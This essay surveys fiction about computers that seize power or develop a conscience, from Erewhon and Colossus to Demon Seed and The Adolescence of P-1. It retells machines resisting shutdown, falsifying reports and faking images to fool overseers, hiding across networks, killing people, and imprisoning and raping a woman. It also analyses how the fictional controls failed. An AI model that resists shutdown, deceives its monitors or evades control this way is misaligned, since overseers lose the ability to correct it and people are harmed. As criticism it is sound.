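# Fiction about computers that take over the world, and about machines that develop a conscience

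## The two plots and the stories that came before Demon Seed

Stories about computers that seize power over people are among the most familiar in science fiction. Usually, engineers build a very powerful computer and give it a job, the computer takes control of a house, an army or all of society, and people try to switch it off too late. In a rarer kind of story, a machine comes to see that an act is wrong and behaves differently because of it. Both kinds reached large audiences from the 1970s on, through *Demon Seed* (a novel of 1973 and a film of 1977), *WarGames* (1983), the *Terminator* films and the television series *Person of Interest*. Most of their plot elements had already appeared in print or on screen by 1972.

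In these stories, a *supercomputer* is a single computing system far more capable than any person, whether it fills a building or runs across a network. A *takeover* happens when a machine gains power over people that they can no longer take back. A computer that malfunctions and kills someone has not taken over if the survivors can still switch it off. *Shutdown* means people switching the machine off or trying to. The machine's *given purpose* is the task its builders assigned to it, which may differ from what it comes to want.

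*Conscience* means a machine's own judgement that an act is wrong, where that judgement leads it to act against its orders, its programming or its interest. Suppose a military computer has orders to bomb a city and holds its fire. It has a conscience if it would have refused even with victory certain, but not if it held back only because it expected a ruinous counterattack. Good behaviour alone doesn't show that a machine has a conscience. Isaac Asimov's robots have a built-in rule against harming people, so one of them may behave well without ever having judged anything for itself. Writers seldom show what a machine would have done with better odds, so the reader usually has to judge by what it gives up by refusing.

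Samuel Butler was already worrying about both matters in *Erewhon* (1872). He worked some earlier articles on Darwin and machines into a mock treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, which his narrator claims to translate from the language of an imaginary country. The treatise argues that nobody looking at the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have guessed that consciousness could come out of it, so the dullness of present machines offers "no security" about future ones. Its imaginary author fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants the more advanced ones destroyed while people can still do it. He doubts that human moral influence can keep machines in check, since he would not place "much trust in the moral sense of any machine". E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) then imagined a takeover that happens through dependence,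 without a revolt. People live alone in underground cells while one worldwide Machine feeds them, doctors them and carries their conversations. "We cannot make it do our will now," a young man called Kuno tells his mother. Nobody understands the whole Machine, people start praying to it, and when the apparatus that mends it needs mending, their civilisation dies. Kuno suspects that the Machine would let people die if it could run without them, but Forster never shows it wanting anything.

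In the pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s, artificial brains often went mad and turned on their creators, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry. H. Bruce Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, describes a typical story, Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which an atom-powered metal brain builds a rampaging army of robots 300 feet tall. By 1946 the plot was stale enough to joke about, and the narrator of Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" assures the reader that his computer is not "one of these ambitious robots you read about". Because the computers of the 1940s and 1950s were so big, Franklin explains, writers commonly imagined their descendants as colossal, sometimes with one central intelligence doing all of a society's computing. Writers who had learned about computers from the building of ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, mostly failed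 to foresee the microprocessor. The SF Encyclopedia cites a John Wyndham book in which people still load programs from packs of punched cards in 2044. Few readers or cinemagoers had ever used a computer, so, as The Dissolve's *Part Eight* puts it, computers "seemed capable of anything". A single huge machine also keeps a takeover plot simple, because once it has the controls and the door is locked, nobody can get back in.

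### Colossus

That is what happens in *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, and in Joseph Sargent's film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The plot's steps are described here in order because later takeover stories reuse so many of them.

Charles Forbin, a computer scientist, designs Colossus to control the nuclear weapons of the United States (in the novel, of a "United States of North America"). It sits inside the Rocky Mountains, and in the film it has its own reactor and a radioactive moat. The unemotional machine is meant to guard the peace better than frightened politicians can and to be safe from enemy sabotage, but its own side can't sabotage it either. In the novel, Forbin has doubts, but the President dismisses them and is glad to be rid of the burden.

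Almost at once, Colossus reports that there is another system, which its makers did not know. The Soviet Union has built a counterpart called Guardian. Colossus asks for a link to it, and both governments agree, the American President partly because he hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. In the film, the two computers begin with two times one, which amuses the people watching. They soon move on to mathematics that nobody can follow, and then to a private language.

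The leaders fear that secrets will leak and cut the link. Both machines demand that it be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The humans hurriedly reconnect them. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town, and the Soviet government tells the press that a meteorite did it. In the novel the machines destroy both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands. From then on, everyone knows that the machines will retaliate if humans interfere.

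Resistance then has to be secret, and Colossus makes secrecy hard. When Forbin meets Guardian's Soviet designer to plan a way out, the computers have the designer killed as redundant and put Forbin under constant watch. Forbin gets a little privacy by pretending that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress, and she carries messages between him and his team. The film's plotters try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has the programmers responsible executed. The plotters also plan to replace the missiles' detonators with fakes, which they expect to take three years. When Colossus orders both governments to re-aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control, the plotters celebrate because the work will let them disarm the weapons much faster. Colossus seems not to notice what they are doing.

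The machine, now merged with Guardian, has noticed the tampering. In a worldwide broadcast it offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead". Then it sets off two of the missiles the plotters had tampered with, killing thousands more, so that people will learn from experience. It plans a still larger computer complex on Crete (the Isle of Wight in the novel), which will displace 500,000 people. It tells Forbin that there will be no more war and that, in time, people will come to love it. The film ends with his answer, "Never!" Jones's novel ends one word later, with "Never?"

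Colossus is more than a pulp brain because it has not gone mad and does its job. "The object to construct me is to prevent war," it says in a line that Cynthia Scott quotes in a short piece on the film, and by the end it has prevented war. For The Dissolve, the flaw is that Colossus cannot tell the spirit of its mission from the letter, and there is "no spite there, just reason". According to the same article, Vincent Canby wondered in his *New York Times* review whether the villain might really be the hero. That is a fair question about the outcome, but it doesn't give Colossus a conscience. Overruling its owners to stop them fighting doesn't show that Colossus has judged war to be wrong, because it was told to prevent war, and it treats the dead of the Siberian town only as losses incurred in doing so. Colossus disobeys its builders' orders to serve their own purpose, which is a more interesting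 failure than disobedience for its own sake, and later writers borrowed it freely.

*Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, is more critical. It calls the film's critique so obvious and implausible as to be "disarmingly ineffectual", because the plot works only if the audience accepts that both superpowers would irrevocably hand over their missiles. It also criticizes the film for letting the scientists escape nearly all blame. The objection about plausibility is sound, but the handover matters less than the difficulty of reversing it. A government could gradually lose the ability to take back control without ever choosing to, much as Forster's people did.

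Jones did not leave the machine in charge for good, but his two sequels hardly amount to a human victory. The last, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), opens with Colossus out of action and Martians arriving to take half of the Earth's oxygen.

### HAL and AM

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a Jupiter-bound spacecraft in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills for a smaller and stranger reason. It talks pleasantly with the two astronauts who are awake, then reports an equipment fault that seems not to exist. The astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship, cuts the life support of the crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man, David Bowman, back in, saying the mission is "too important" for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's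 memory modules one by one. The film leaves the motive open. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year explains that HAL had a general duty to report information accurately but special orders to hide the true purpose of the voyage from the two men, and that with the crew dead it would no longer have to lie. Franklin describes HAL as driven psychotic by a "programmed lie". HAL therefore kills partly to avoid shutdown and partly to escape two conflicting instructions, both written by people. Its discomfort with lying is not recognisable as a moral judgement, because it prefers murder to deceit.

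In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the American, Russian and Chinese supercomputers fighting a nuclear war merge into one conscious being, AM, which wipes out humanity except for five people. It keeps them alive in the caverns of its own circuitry to torture them for ever. Colossus would have seen no use in this. AM has no mission left to protect, and nothing in a military computer's purpose calls for torture, so hatred is the only motive that fits.

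### Friendlier machines

Some writers had always portrayed computers favourably. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), as the SF Encyclopedia summarises it, a benevolent machine intelligence says goodbye to the human race so that people will not stagnate through dependence on its generosity. Forster's story deals with the same problem, but Campbell's ends the opposite way, with the machine recognising the harm and leaving. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) returned to the darker view of machines that replace human effort.

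Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) appeared in the same year as *Colossus*, but its politics are almost the reverse. Mike, the central computer of a lunar colony, helps the colonists win their independence from an authoritarian Earth in a rerun of the American Revolution. The colony's reliance on Mike gives it the reach of a Colossus, which it uses to help the people who live there. Franklin calls this perhaps the most sympathetic role any fictional computer played in the period, and notes that Mike also raises questions about its own identity. But siding with the colonists does not by itself show that Mike judges Earth's rule to be wrong, since a machine can join a revolution out of friendship or curiosity.

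David Gerrold's *When Harlie Was One* (1972, revised in 1988) also centres on a self-aware computer. The SF Encyclopedia groups HARLIE with Mike among its "speculative exercises in machine existentialism", stories that are more about what it is like to be such a mind than about what it might take over.

The clearest early case of a machine with a conscience is in "The Ultimate Computer", an episode of the television series *Star Trek* that aired on 8 March 1968. The machine, M-5, shows its conscience just after it has killed several hundred people. Starfleet installs M-5 on the starship *Enterprise* to see whether it can do the work of the crew. Its designer, Richard Daystrom, has modelled it on his own memory patterns, or "engrams", so it thinks somewhat like a person. Myers and Atkinson (2010) set out the plot in detail in *Star Trek Re-Watch*. M-5 wins its first mock battle easily, then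 destroys an unmanned freighter that was not part of the exercise. When Captain Kirk tries to switch it off, a force field throws him back across the room. A crewman tries to unplug it and dies. When the engineers try to cut its control of navigation, M-5 reroutes the controls, and they are left working on dead circuits. M-5 has now taken over a single ship. Four starships, including the two from the first battle, then arrive for another drill. M-5 does not know that the battle is a game and attacks them with full force.

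When Kirk finally talks to it, M-5 explains that it must survive so that it can protect people by replacing them in dangerous work, which is the kind of reasoning that Colossus uses. Kirk asks whether it must survive by murder. It replies that it cannot murder, because "murder is contrary to the laws of man and God". Kirk makes it see that it killed the crew of the starship *Excalibur*. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, M-5 believes that the penalty for such a crime is death, and it deactivates itself. M-5, which the TrekCore summary calls "penitent", leaves the *Enterprise* defenceless against the ships it has been attacking.

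M-5 passes the test, though cynics will say that Kirk merely tricked it. He had tricked a machine earlier in the same season, in "The Changeling". That machine was Nomad, a space probe whose programming had collided with that of an alien probe and which, as *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015) recounts, now combined an order to seek out new life with an order to sterilise. Nomad excused its killings on the ground that the victims were imperfect. Kirk showed it that it had made errors too, and it applied its rule about imperfection to itself, which required only an idea of defect. Kirk's argument to M-5 has the same structure, but it depends on the premise that killing people is wrong. M-5 also had no practical reason to stop, since it was winning the battle and had been fighting to survive.

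M-5 passes, but with a conscience copied from its inventor, Daystrom. TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* argues that the machine is condemned by Daystrom's own ethical beliefs, which it received with his engrams. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, another essay on the University of Southern California site, traces its murderous behaviour to Daystrom's unstable emotional profile, and he does break down on the bridge while trying to reason with it. If both readings are right, the same copied mind supplied the violence and the remorse, and the remorse had no effect for most of the episode because M-5 had never applied the word murder to what it was doing. Atkinson reasonably asks why nobody tried talking to M-5 before it blew up the ships.

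## Demon Seed and the computer that refuses an order

The scientists in *Demon Seed* talk to their computer from its first days, which Atkinson complains nobody tried with M-5, and it tells them plainly what it objects to and what it wants. The film, which Donald Cammell directed for MGM, opened in April 1977 and adapts a 1973 novel by Dean Koontz. Its computer, Proteus IV, refuses on moral grounds to help mine the oceans. It also imprisons its maker's wife in her own house and rapes her so that she will bear it a child. Proteus could serve as an example both for people who argue that a machine could develop a conscience and for people who argue that it would turn on humans.

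### From the laboratory to the house

Alex Harris (Fritz Weaver) runs the Proteus project at ICON's Institute for Data Analysis, which has kept it secret for eight years. Proteus is partly organic. The blog Sci Fi Film Fiesta gives Harris's description of synthetic RNA molecules that form their own connections as they learn. The machine's stated purpose is to answer questions, and its owners have particular ones in mind. According to the film review site Frame Rated, mining companies, financial corporations and the military have paid for Proteus and set aside only 20 per cent of its time for Harris's own research.

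After only 91 hours of purely theoretical research, Proteus finds a treatment for leukaemia, the disease that killed the Harrises' young daughter. One of the company's managers asks whether anyone is taking steps to patent it.

Proteus then asks to speak to Harris. It has received a request for a program to extract ores from the ocean floor, and it wants to know what the metal is for. Harris answers that Proteus can't expect a reason with every request. Proteus replies that reason is the one emotion its makers allowed it, and that they did not design its mind "for mindless labor". It asks for a terminal of its own so that it can study man, "his isometric body and his glass-jaw mind". Harris says that none is free. "When are you going to let me out of this box?" Proteus asks, and Harris switches off the link and leaves. The computer turns itself back on and remarks that a terminal is available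 after all.

The terminal is in the basement laboratory of Harris's house, which he has just left because his marriage is failing. His wife Susan (Julie Christie), a child psychologist, still lives there. A computerised butler called Alfred controls the doors, the heating, the cameras and the kitchen. The house also has Joshua, a robot arm on a motorised wheelchair.

That night an alarm sounds and stops by itself. In the morning Alfred puts cream in Susan's coffee, though it should know she doesn't take any. She phones her husband's colleague Walter Gabler, who tells her the house system "doesn't decide things". When she tries to go out, the doors don't respond. A voice on the telephone refuses to put her call through, says it is Proteus, and tells her she may not leave. She tries a door by hand, and an electric shock knocks her unconscious. Joshua carries her to the basement, where Proteus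 straps her down for a medical examination. Gabler comes to the house, but Proteus shows him a synthetic image of Susan on the door monitor saying everything is fine, and he leaves. The next day she throws her breakfast at the camera lenses. Proteus heats the kitchen and its floor until she collapses.

Proteus then tells Susan it wants a child by her. She threatens to kill herself with a carving knife, and Proteus shows her one of her patients, a girl called Amy, being electrocuted by the doorbell on the security screens. Susan drops the knife, then learns that the pictures were fake and Amy is unhurt. Gabler comes back, suspicious, and fights off Joshua, but Proteus kills him with a second machine, which it has built in the basement out of metal triangles that fold into any shape. Proteus warns Susan that it will alter her brain if she doesn't cooperate, and she eventually stops resisting.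 Giving in to a jailer's torture and threats is not consent, though Frame Rated writes that she "eventually consents, albeit under prolonged duress". Proteus rapes her, and she becomes pregnant.

The pregnancy takes 28 days, and Proteus moves the newborn to an incubator before Susan can see it. ICON has found out that its computer has been using a telescope array without permission. People there wonder whether it will get into a hydrogen bomb next or tell "the truth about everything, to everyone", and they decide to shut it down. Harris thinks of the terminal in his basement and drives home. Proteus tells the couple to leave the child in the incubator for five days and then goes dead; accounts of the film differ on whether ICON destroys it or it destroys itself. Susan pulls out one of the support tubes, and a hideous figure in metal plates climbs out and falls over. Under the plates is a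 girl, a copy of the daughter the Harrises lost, who says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice.

### Three failures of control

Proteus gets its connection to the outside world through a household oversight, whereas Colossus got one because two governments agreed to it. According to an old plot summary, Wikipedia's *Demon Seed* (2008), Harris telephones Gabler early in the film and asks him to shut down the terminal in the house. He apparently never checks that this was done. When he tells Proteus that no terminal is free, he seems to believe it, and he goes on believing it for a month while his wife is a prisoner. The house terminal is Proteus's only outside connection, so ICON's precautions were nearly complete, but one connection was enough, and Proteus was better placed than Harris to find out whether it was live. Harris also misunderstands his own switch, which ends the conversation but leaves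 Proteus running.

The house fails in a different way, because nothing in it breaks. A character calls it "more secure than Fort Knox", and its steel shutters and locks do hold, but Susan never controlled the system that operates them. Isaacson (2025), in *The tradwife-ghost in the machine*, points out that Harris installed the security devices without giving his wife any insight into how they work. Once Proteus has the system, she has no other way to open a door. Her friends can't check on her independently either, since the telephone and the door monitor are both part of the house system. Gabler's first visit is the sort of check that should have saved her, but it fails because he relies on that system to tell him what is happening inside.

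David Pynadath, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, made the same point as a joke in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2008), which treats Harris's home as a checklist for an evil computer looking for a house. He particularly recommends "assistive technology", since a helpful robot arm can do a great deal of harm and is easy to explain innocently to nosy supervisors.

The third failure is Harris's attitude. His computer questions an assignment, complains about the work and asks to be let out, all in one conversation. He treats this as a fault and cuts the link. His colleague Soong Yen has already switched the system off in agitation when it began to theorise about a history book she was reading to it. Neither of them seems to ask what a machine with these opinions will do if its requests are refused. A frank reply about the ocean floor would probably not have saved Susan, because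 Proteus wanted a body as well as an explanation. But the conversation was ICON's best source of information about its machine, and Harris ended it just as it became informative. The company also cannot tell a justified objection from a malfunction. It treats Proteus's final refusal to mine the sea as a breakdown, though many viewers will think Proteus is right.

### The sea and the woman

In the film's most quoted scene, Proteus says of the mining, "I refuse to assist you in the rape of the earth." It says the project would mean "the destruction of a thousand billion sea creatures" to satisfy "man's appetite for metal", and calls this insane. Its owners care about the cobalt market and "the high finance of manganese futures", but Proteus says it cares about the uncertain futures of seashores, deserts and children.

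In Sci Fi Film Fiesta's scene-by-scene account, Proteus gives this speech after it has locked Susan in, examined her by force and heated the kitchen. Summaries often put the speech before the capture of the house, as Isaacson does, which makes Proteus look like a noble machine that later went wrong. Frame Rated explains the whole scheme as a race for survival, because Proteus knows its masters won't tolerate a refusal. That may be why Proteus hurries later on, but it hadn't yet refused anything when it seized the house. It had asked a question, complained about its work and failed to get a terminal.

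Proteus condemns the rape of the earth while it is holding a woman prisoner, and soon afterwards it rapes her. Nearly everyone who writes about the film notices the contradiction. Cinematic Catharsis (2017), a film blog, argues that it shows the moral awakening was never serious. The refusal leads the audience to believe in a conscience that the rest of the film treats as "little more than window dressing". Some of the dialogue supports this view. Proteus complained that the mining was beneath its abilities before it called the mining wrong, so the moral objection looks like a pretext. It also tells ICON that it is concerned for the future of children, but tells Susan that it would destroy 10,000 of them if their deaths "were necessary to ensure the birth of my child", which suggests that it changes its stated values to get what it wants from each listener.

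Proteus gains nothing by refusing, which counts against this reading. Pynadath jokingly lists Proteus's idealism as a design flaw and notes that a more pragmatic machine would have done the minimum for its owners and spent the remaining time on its own projects. The joke is also a good argument that the refusal is sincere. By the time of the speech, Proteus has a house, a laboratory and a captive, and it needs about a month without interference. The safest course is to design the mining program and keep the sponsors happy. Instead, it quarrels with them when it most needs to be left alone, over creatures that can do nothing for it. The refusal qualifies as an act of conscience under the definition used for M-5.

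In *Enter the Blue Void*, an essay for the film journal *Reverse Shot*, McKenzie goes further and applies the contradiction to the audience. People already accept the destruction of less intelligent animals for human ends, and Harris's own research gives apes leukaemia in the hope of curing children. McKenzie asks whether a supercomputer as far above people as people are above apes has the same right to use them. She also asks whether it is acceptable for Proteus to ravage the ocean for human gain but not to do the same to Susan for its own. Without excusing the rape, she argues that Proteus learned from its makers to treat lesser beings as material, and that it differs from them mainly in which beings it counts as lesser.

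The argument works against Harris, but it doesn't quite describe Proteus. A machine that ranked creatures by intelligence and let the higher use the lower would not object to mining the sea. Proteus gives weight to sea creatures, which rank far below Susan on any such scale, but none to her. Nobody else could check its "mathematics of necessity," because Proteus declares that its own child outweighs 10,000 others and never says how it got the figure.

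Proteus does give a reason: "This child is the world's hope." It says it offered man the triumph of reason and was turned down, but "My child will not be so easily ignored." Paul Sherman, in an article on the DVD that forms part of TCM's *Demon Seed*, takes this at face value and says Proteus wants a child so that its environmental views will survive when ICON shuts it down. On this reading, the rape and the refusal are both parts of one plan to save the world. Isaacson likens this way of thinking to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and, at the extreme end, to the ideology of the Zizians, a fringe offshoot of the rationalist community. The comparison is unfair to effective altruists in one respect. They argue about how to count everybody's welfare impartially, whereas Proteus judges its own case and would benefit most, since the child is to carry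 its mind.

Proteus's morality is therefore better described as sincere but partial. It makes a real moral judgement about the sea but fails to apply it to what it is doing in the basement. M-5 had a similar failure until Kirk argued with it, and Susan tries to argue with Proteus too. She tells it that people aren't machines, and that it ought to understand fear, because fear stops people sleeping and eating and makes them violent. Proteus carries on as before. It can name the crime but, unlike M-5, seems to have no horror of it that anyone could appeal to. When it spares Amy, the viewer may briefly suspect a scruple, until it volunteers the remark about the 10,000 children.

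Proteus's sincerity about the sea should worry the people at ICON more than hypocrisy would, because they could have rightly believed every word of its speech and still had no idea how it would treat a person in its power.

### Three versions of the story

Koontz first published *Demon Seed* as a paperback original. He rewrote it heavily in 1997, and the new version has almost entirely replaced the old. The table draws on a review site, The Bedlam Files, which compares both novels and the film; a note by the critic Stephen Bissette, reproduced in *Demon Seed (Film)* on the fan site Collecting Koontz; and Mawr Gorshin's *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’*, a long reading of the film and the rewrite.

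| | Novel (1973) | Film (1977) | Rewritten novel (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | Susan and Proteus in turn | None, though some shots show what Proteus sees | Proteus alone |
| Motive | A new race of computerised humans, then desire for Susan herself | A child that can feel the world and that people will have to accept | Life in the flesh, and what Proteus calls love for Susan |
| Physical means | Tendrils | Joshua and the folding polyhedron | Shenk, a man whose body Proteus controls |
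| Ending | A last-minute rescue | Proteus is gone, but the child speaks with its voice | Susan pulls the plugs before Proteus can move its mind into the child |
| Power gained | One house | One house, and for a while a telescope array | One house and one man |

In both novels, but not in the film, Susan is a recluse who is afraid of men because a relative molested her as a child (an uncle in the first version, her father in the second). The Bedlam Files says that the screenwriters made her normal and therefore dull. In the 1973 book her isolation helps the machine, because she sees nobody and can disappear into her house unnoticed. The film adds a separation and a faked video to get the same result.

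The change of narrator in the 1997 rewrite affects the moral question most. In the film, other characters and the camera show what Proteus does, so the viewer can compare its speeches with its conduct. In the rewrite, Proteus tells the whole story, pleading with Harris from what it calls "this bottomless darkness". It describes itself as truthful and opposed to violence, but its own story proves otherwise. It reads Susan's diary and thinks this merely indiscreet. It says that it loves her, but it had considered the actress Winona Ryder first. Mawr Gorshin wonders whether its misery is real or a way to make Harris pity it and give it a terminal, and the book gives the reader no outside view to settle the question. The Bedlam Files takes these monologues as an attempt to satirise male attitudes to women and finds them dreary. The satire does at least make the machine's contradictions hard to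 miss, since they appear nearly every time it describes its own character.

The two sites disagree about Shenk. The Bedlam Files calls him a reanimated corpse. In Mawr Gorshin's much more detailed account, he is a living convict whom Proteus breaks out of prison and uses as a tool. If that is right, Proteus controls a man in the rewrite just as it controls the house. The change suits a book about control, although it loses the film's best image, the polyhedron.

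Proteus never rules more than one household in any version, but its ambitions are much larger. It wants a new race in the first novel and a messiah in the rewrite, and in the film it promises a child who will bring reason to mankind. The 1973 novel ends with a warning that men, busy with their differences of race and philosophy, "had ignored the much larger threat which had grown behind them", meaning the machine. The story gives this warning little support, since Proteus controlled only one mansion and the rescue has just shown that people can still win.

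The film's ending is the only one in which the humans may not have won. According to Frame Rated, Proteus is gambling that people will accept a flesh-and-blood version of it as a thinking being, so that switching it off would be murder. Colossus protected itself from shutdown with missiles, and HAL tried to do so by killing the crew. To shut Proteus down, Susan and Harris would have to kill a little girl with their dead daughter's face, and they can't do it. ICON has taken back its computer and Susan can leave the house, but Harris is holding the girl through whom Proteus hoped to survive, and nobody knows what she will do when she grows up.

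### Reception

Reviews in 1977 were mixed, and several were contemptuous. *Variety* praised the direction and a "most credible and literate screenplay". Vincent Canby, who had partly sided with Colossus seven years earlier, called *Demon Seed* "gadget-happy American moviemaking at its most ponderously silly" in the *New York Times*. Gary Arnold of the *Washington Post* thought Cammell had missed a chance to satirize the battle of the sexes and had made "a dopey celebration of an obstetric abomination". John Pym, in the *Monthly Film Bulletin*, wanted a more sympathetic computer to set against its creators, which the film might have provided if it had taken the refusal speech more seriously.

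The advertising can't have helped. According to TCM, the posters showed Christie partly undressed on her back and claimed that no woman had ever been "violated as profanely". Frame Rated blames a campaign that never settled on selling the film as Satanic horror, sexploitation or intellectual science fiction. *Star Wars* also opened a few weeks later. The novel benefited much more from the film than the studio did. The tie-in edition sold two million copies, according to The Bedlam Files, and gave Koontz his first bestseller. The same site reports Koontz's recollection that the main objection to the book in 1973 was that nobody would ever have a computer at home.

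Koontz came to think poorly of the original *Demon Seed*. He bought back the rights to many of his early novels to prevent reprints, and in the afterword to the 1997 edition he called the first version "more of a clever idea than a novel". The Bedlam Files says that description better fits the rewrite, and prefers the original for its strangeness.

Later critics have been kinder to the film but remain uneasy about it. The Dissolve finds the premise ludicrous and the execution haunting. The *Demon Seed* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the film a Luddite variation on Frankenstein, "more Horror than sf", and describes Susan's ordeal as calculatedly fetishistic, though it allows that one might admire the film's bravado in putting its "tasteless subtext up there on the surface". The camerawork lends some support to the charge of fetishism. *Demon Seed (1977)*, a short note on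 a University of Southern California site, points to a scene that doesn't affect the plot, in which Proteus watches Susan leave the shower. The audience sees her through the machine's camera and so shares in the voyeurism.

Feminist critics have concentrated on the house. Isaacson draws on the sociologist Judy Wajcman, who argued in 1991 that men designed household technology with little attention to housework, and that this technology tended to lock women more firmly into their traditional roles. Harris fits the description. He has moved out but still feels like the master of the house because his machines run it. Isaacson also draws on the historian Lynn Spigel, who traced the "home of tomorrow" back to the 1940s and found that it promised to free housewives from chores while preserving the home's old hierarchy. For Isaacson, Proteus only reveals a coldness that Susan had lived with throughout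 her marriage.

Isaacson's main criticism, though, is that the film backs away from condemning Proteus. During the rape, Proteus shows Susan a display of stars and shifting geometric shapes, set to romantic music, and Susan looks calm and dreamy. Isaacson argues that the sequence leads the audience to see the assault as "awe-inspiring rather than malevolent". Harris then sides with the machine by stopping Susan when she tries to destroy the child.

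Christine Cornea offers a partial defence in her book *Science Fiction Cinema* (2007), in a passage that Collecting Koontz reprints. Cornea compares the display with the close of *2001*, but notes that *Demon Seed* makes it clear that a machine has produced these images and intends them to "seduce, pacify and placate the unwilling human victim". If so, the beauty is part of the crime, and an attentive viewer should find it sinister. This is convincing for the scene itself, but less so for the last shot, in which the camera moves into the child's eye and finds the same cosmic light. Proteus is dead by then, so nobody in the story is using the images to pacify anyone, and they are addressed only to the audience. Isaacson hears wonder in the music rather than fear or disgust. McKenzie finds the ending ambiguous and sees in it a human reflex of pity for something that may not be human.

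For viewers in the 2020s, the automated house has become the least fantastic part of the story. Screen Slate (2022), a New York film publication, calls the half-computer child ridiculous but argues that the rest of the premise no longer seems outlandish, because men can use the connected devices in an ordinary home to control and abuse the women who live there.

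## Programs that cannot be unplugged, from The Adolescence of P-1 to Mission: Impossible

ICON could shut Proteus down because it owned the building where Proteus ran. A program that has copied itself onto thousands of computers with many different owners can survive the loss of any one of them. Switching them all off at once would work, but banks and airlines run on the same machines, so the shutdown would cause much of the damage people feared from the program. They also might not know which machines to switch off, because operators learn what a computer is doing mainly from its own reports, and a program that controls the computer can falsify them. Proteus fooled Walter Gabler this way with a picture on a door monitor, and a program on a network can do the same to everyone who looks for it.

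In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein", which the SF Encyclopedia dates to the January 1965 issue of *Playboy*, satellites link the world's telephone exchanges into a network large enough to become a mind. The satellites have stopped obeying commands from the ground by the time the engineers decide to shut them down.

Writers of the 1970s were more specific about how a program might travel. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) recounts Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man" (1970), in which a program called VIRUS makes its host computer dial telephone numbers at random until another computer answers, then passes itself down the line. Benford said he had tried the idea with a real program in about 1969, while working at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory. David Gerrold put a similar program into *When HARLIE Was One*, where one character suggests leaving out the telephone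 link to the data banks and another replies that nothing else would be efficient enough. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive releases a "tapeworm" into a national network to publish the government's secrets. These programs all do what some person wants, but the travelling program in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) starts to want things for itself.

### A student's program

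In *The Adolescence of P-1*, Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, discovers the university's IBM mainframe in 1974 and soon becomes obsessed with it. Many people shared a mainframe at that time, and a program called the supervisor controlled what each of them could do. Burgess wants to take over the supervisor. Inspired by a magazine article about matchboxes that can learn to play noughts and crosses, he writes a program that learns. It tries to break into any computer it can reach by telephone line and records what went wrong when it fails. When it succeeds, it installs a copy of itself there with everything it has learned. Burgess calls the area of memory where he keeps the program P-1, and the program later takes that name for itself.

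The university discovers the program and expels Burgess. He continues on rented computer time and makes the program better at avoiding detection, so it now has two drives, to acquire storage and to stay hidden. According to Kirkus Reviews (1977), the version that finally works takes control of 114 systems on its first day. Burgess gets frightened and sends a command that should destroy it. When it stops answering, he concludes that it is dead, although a program built to hide would also have gone silent if it had survived.

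P-1 spends the next few years growing. The *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018), on Palo Alto Networks' blog, describes how the program hides. It falsifies usage reports and disables the blinking lights on the machines. It uses its access to the banks' computers to conceal the cost of its telephone calls. It reads the books stored on publishers' computers, including Shakespeare's plays. It also finds Burgess's name in the comments he left in its code and wonders who he is. One day the mainframe at the firm where Burgess now works stops, and its typewriter prints "CALL GREGORY".

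By then P-1 occupies nearly every computer in the United States, more than 20,000 of them, and can hold a conversation in English. It tells Burgess that it woke up because looking for storage and avoiding detection were enough like hunger and fear for a mind to grow out of them, once it had enough machines to run on.

The best idea in *The Adolescence of P-1* is that a program can start protecting itself without being told to stay alive. Colossus became dangerous by pursuing a mission its makers had thought harmless, but Gregory Burgess never gave P-1 a mission. P-1 hides from the people who would delete it, which is already a way of protecting itself, and by the time it can talk it says, "Gregory, I don't want to die."

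The awakening is harder to believe, since many animals feel hunger and fear but never learn a language. A reviewer in the computer magazine *BYTE* complained in 1981 that Ryan expected far too much of 1970s IBM mainframes and should have set the story in the 1990s. P-1 captures about 5,800 megabytes of memory in total, less than the storage in a cheap phone today.

### What P-1 does to stay alive

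P-1 fears power failures and people, and it is tired of doing the daily work of thousands of mainframes while trying to learn in secret. It therefore wants a home of its own, and it pays Burgess to help build one. Burgess and a scientist called Hundley develop an experimental memory large enough to hold the whole program. P-1 has chosen to live in Pi Delta, a fortified military computer centre that can run for long periods without outside help.

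Burke, a navy investigator, looks into a break-in at Pi Delta, works out that the intruder is a program and traces it to Burgess. Under threat of prison, Burgess and Hundley persuade P-1 to work for the government as the centre's security monitor. P-1 draws up a personality profile of everyone it deals with and decides that Burke is dangerous. It alters a flight controller's display, so the controller gives the pilot bad instructions and Burke's plane crashes.

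The military now decides to destroy P-1, which is much easier because P-1 has moved into a building. P-1 tries to escape over microwave links, but the attackers destroy the antennas. It sets off some of the explosives around the site to keep the soldiers out, until someone convinces it to let them through to avoid more deaths. The soldiers start placing charges in the computer room. Burgess dies trying to stop them, and P-1 detonates the remaining explosives.

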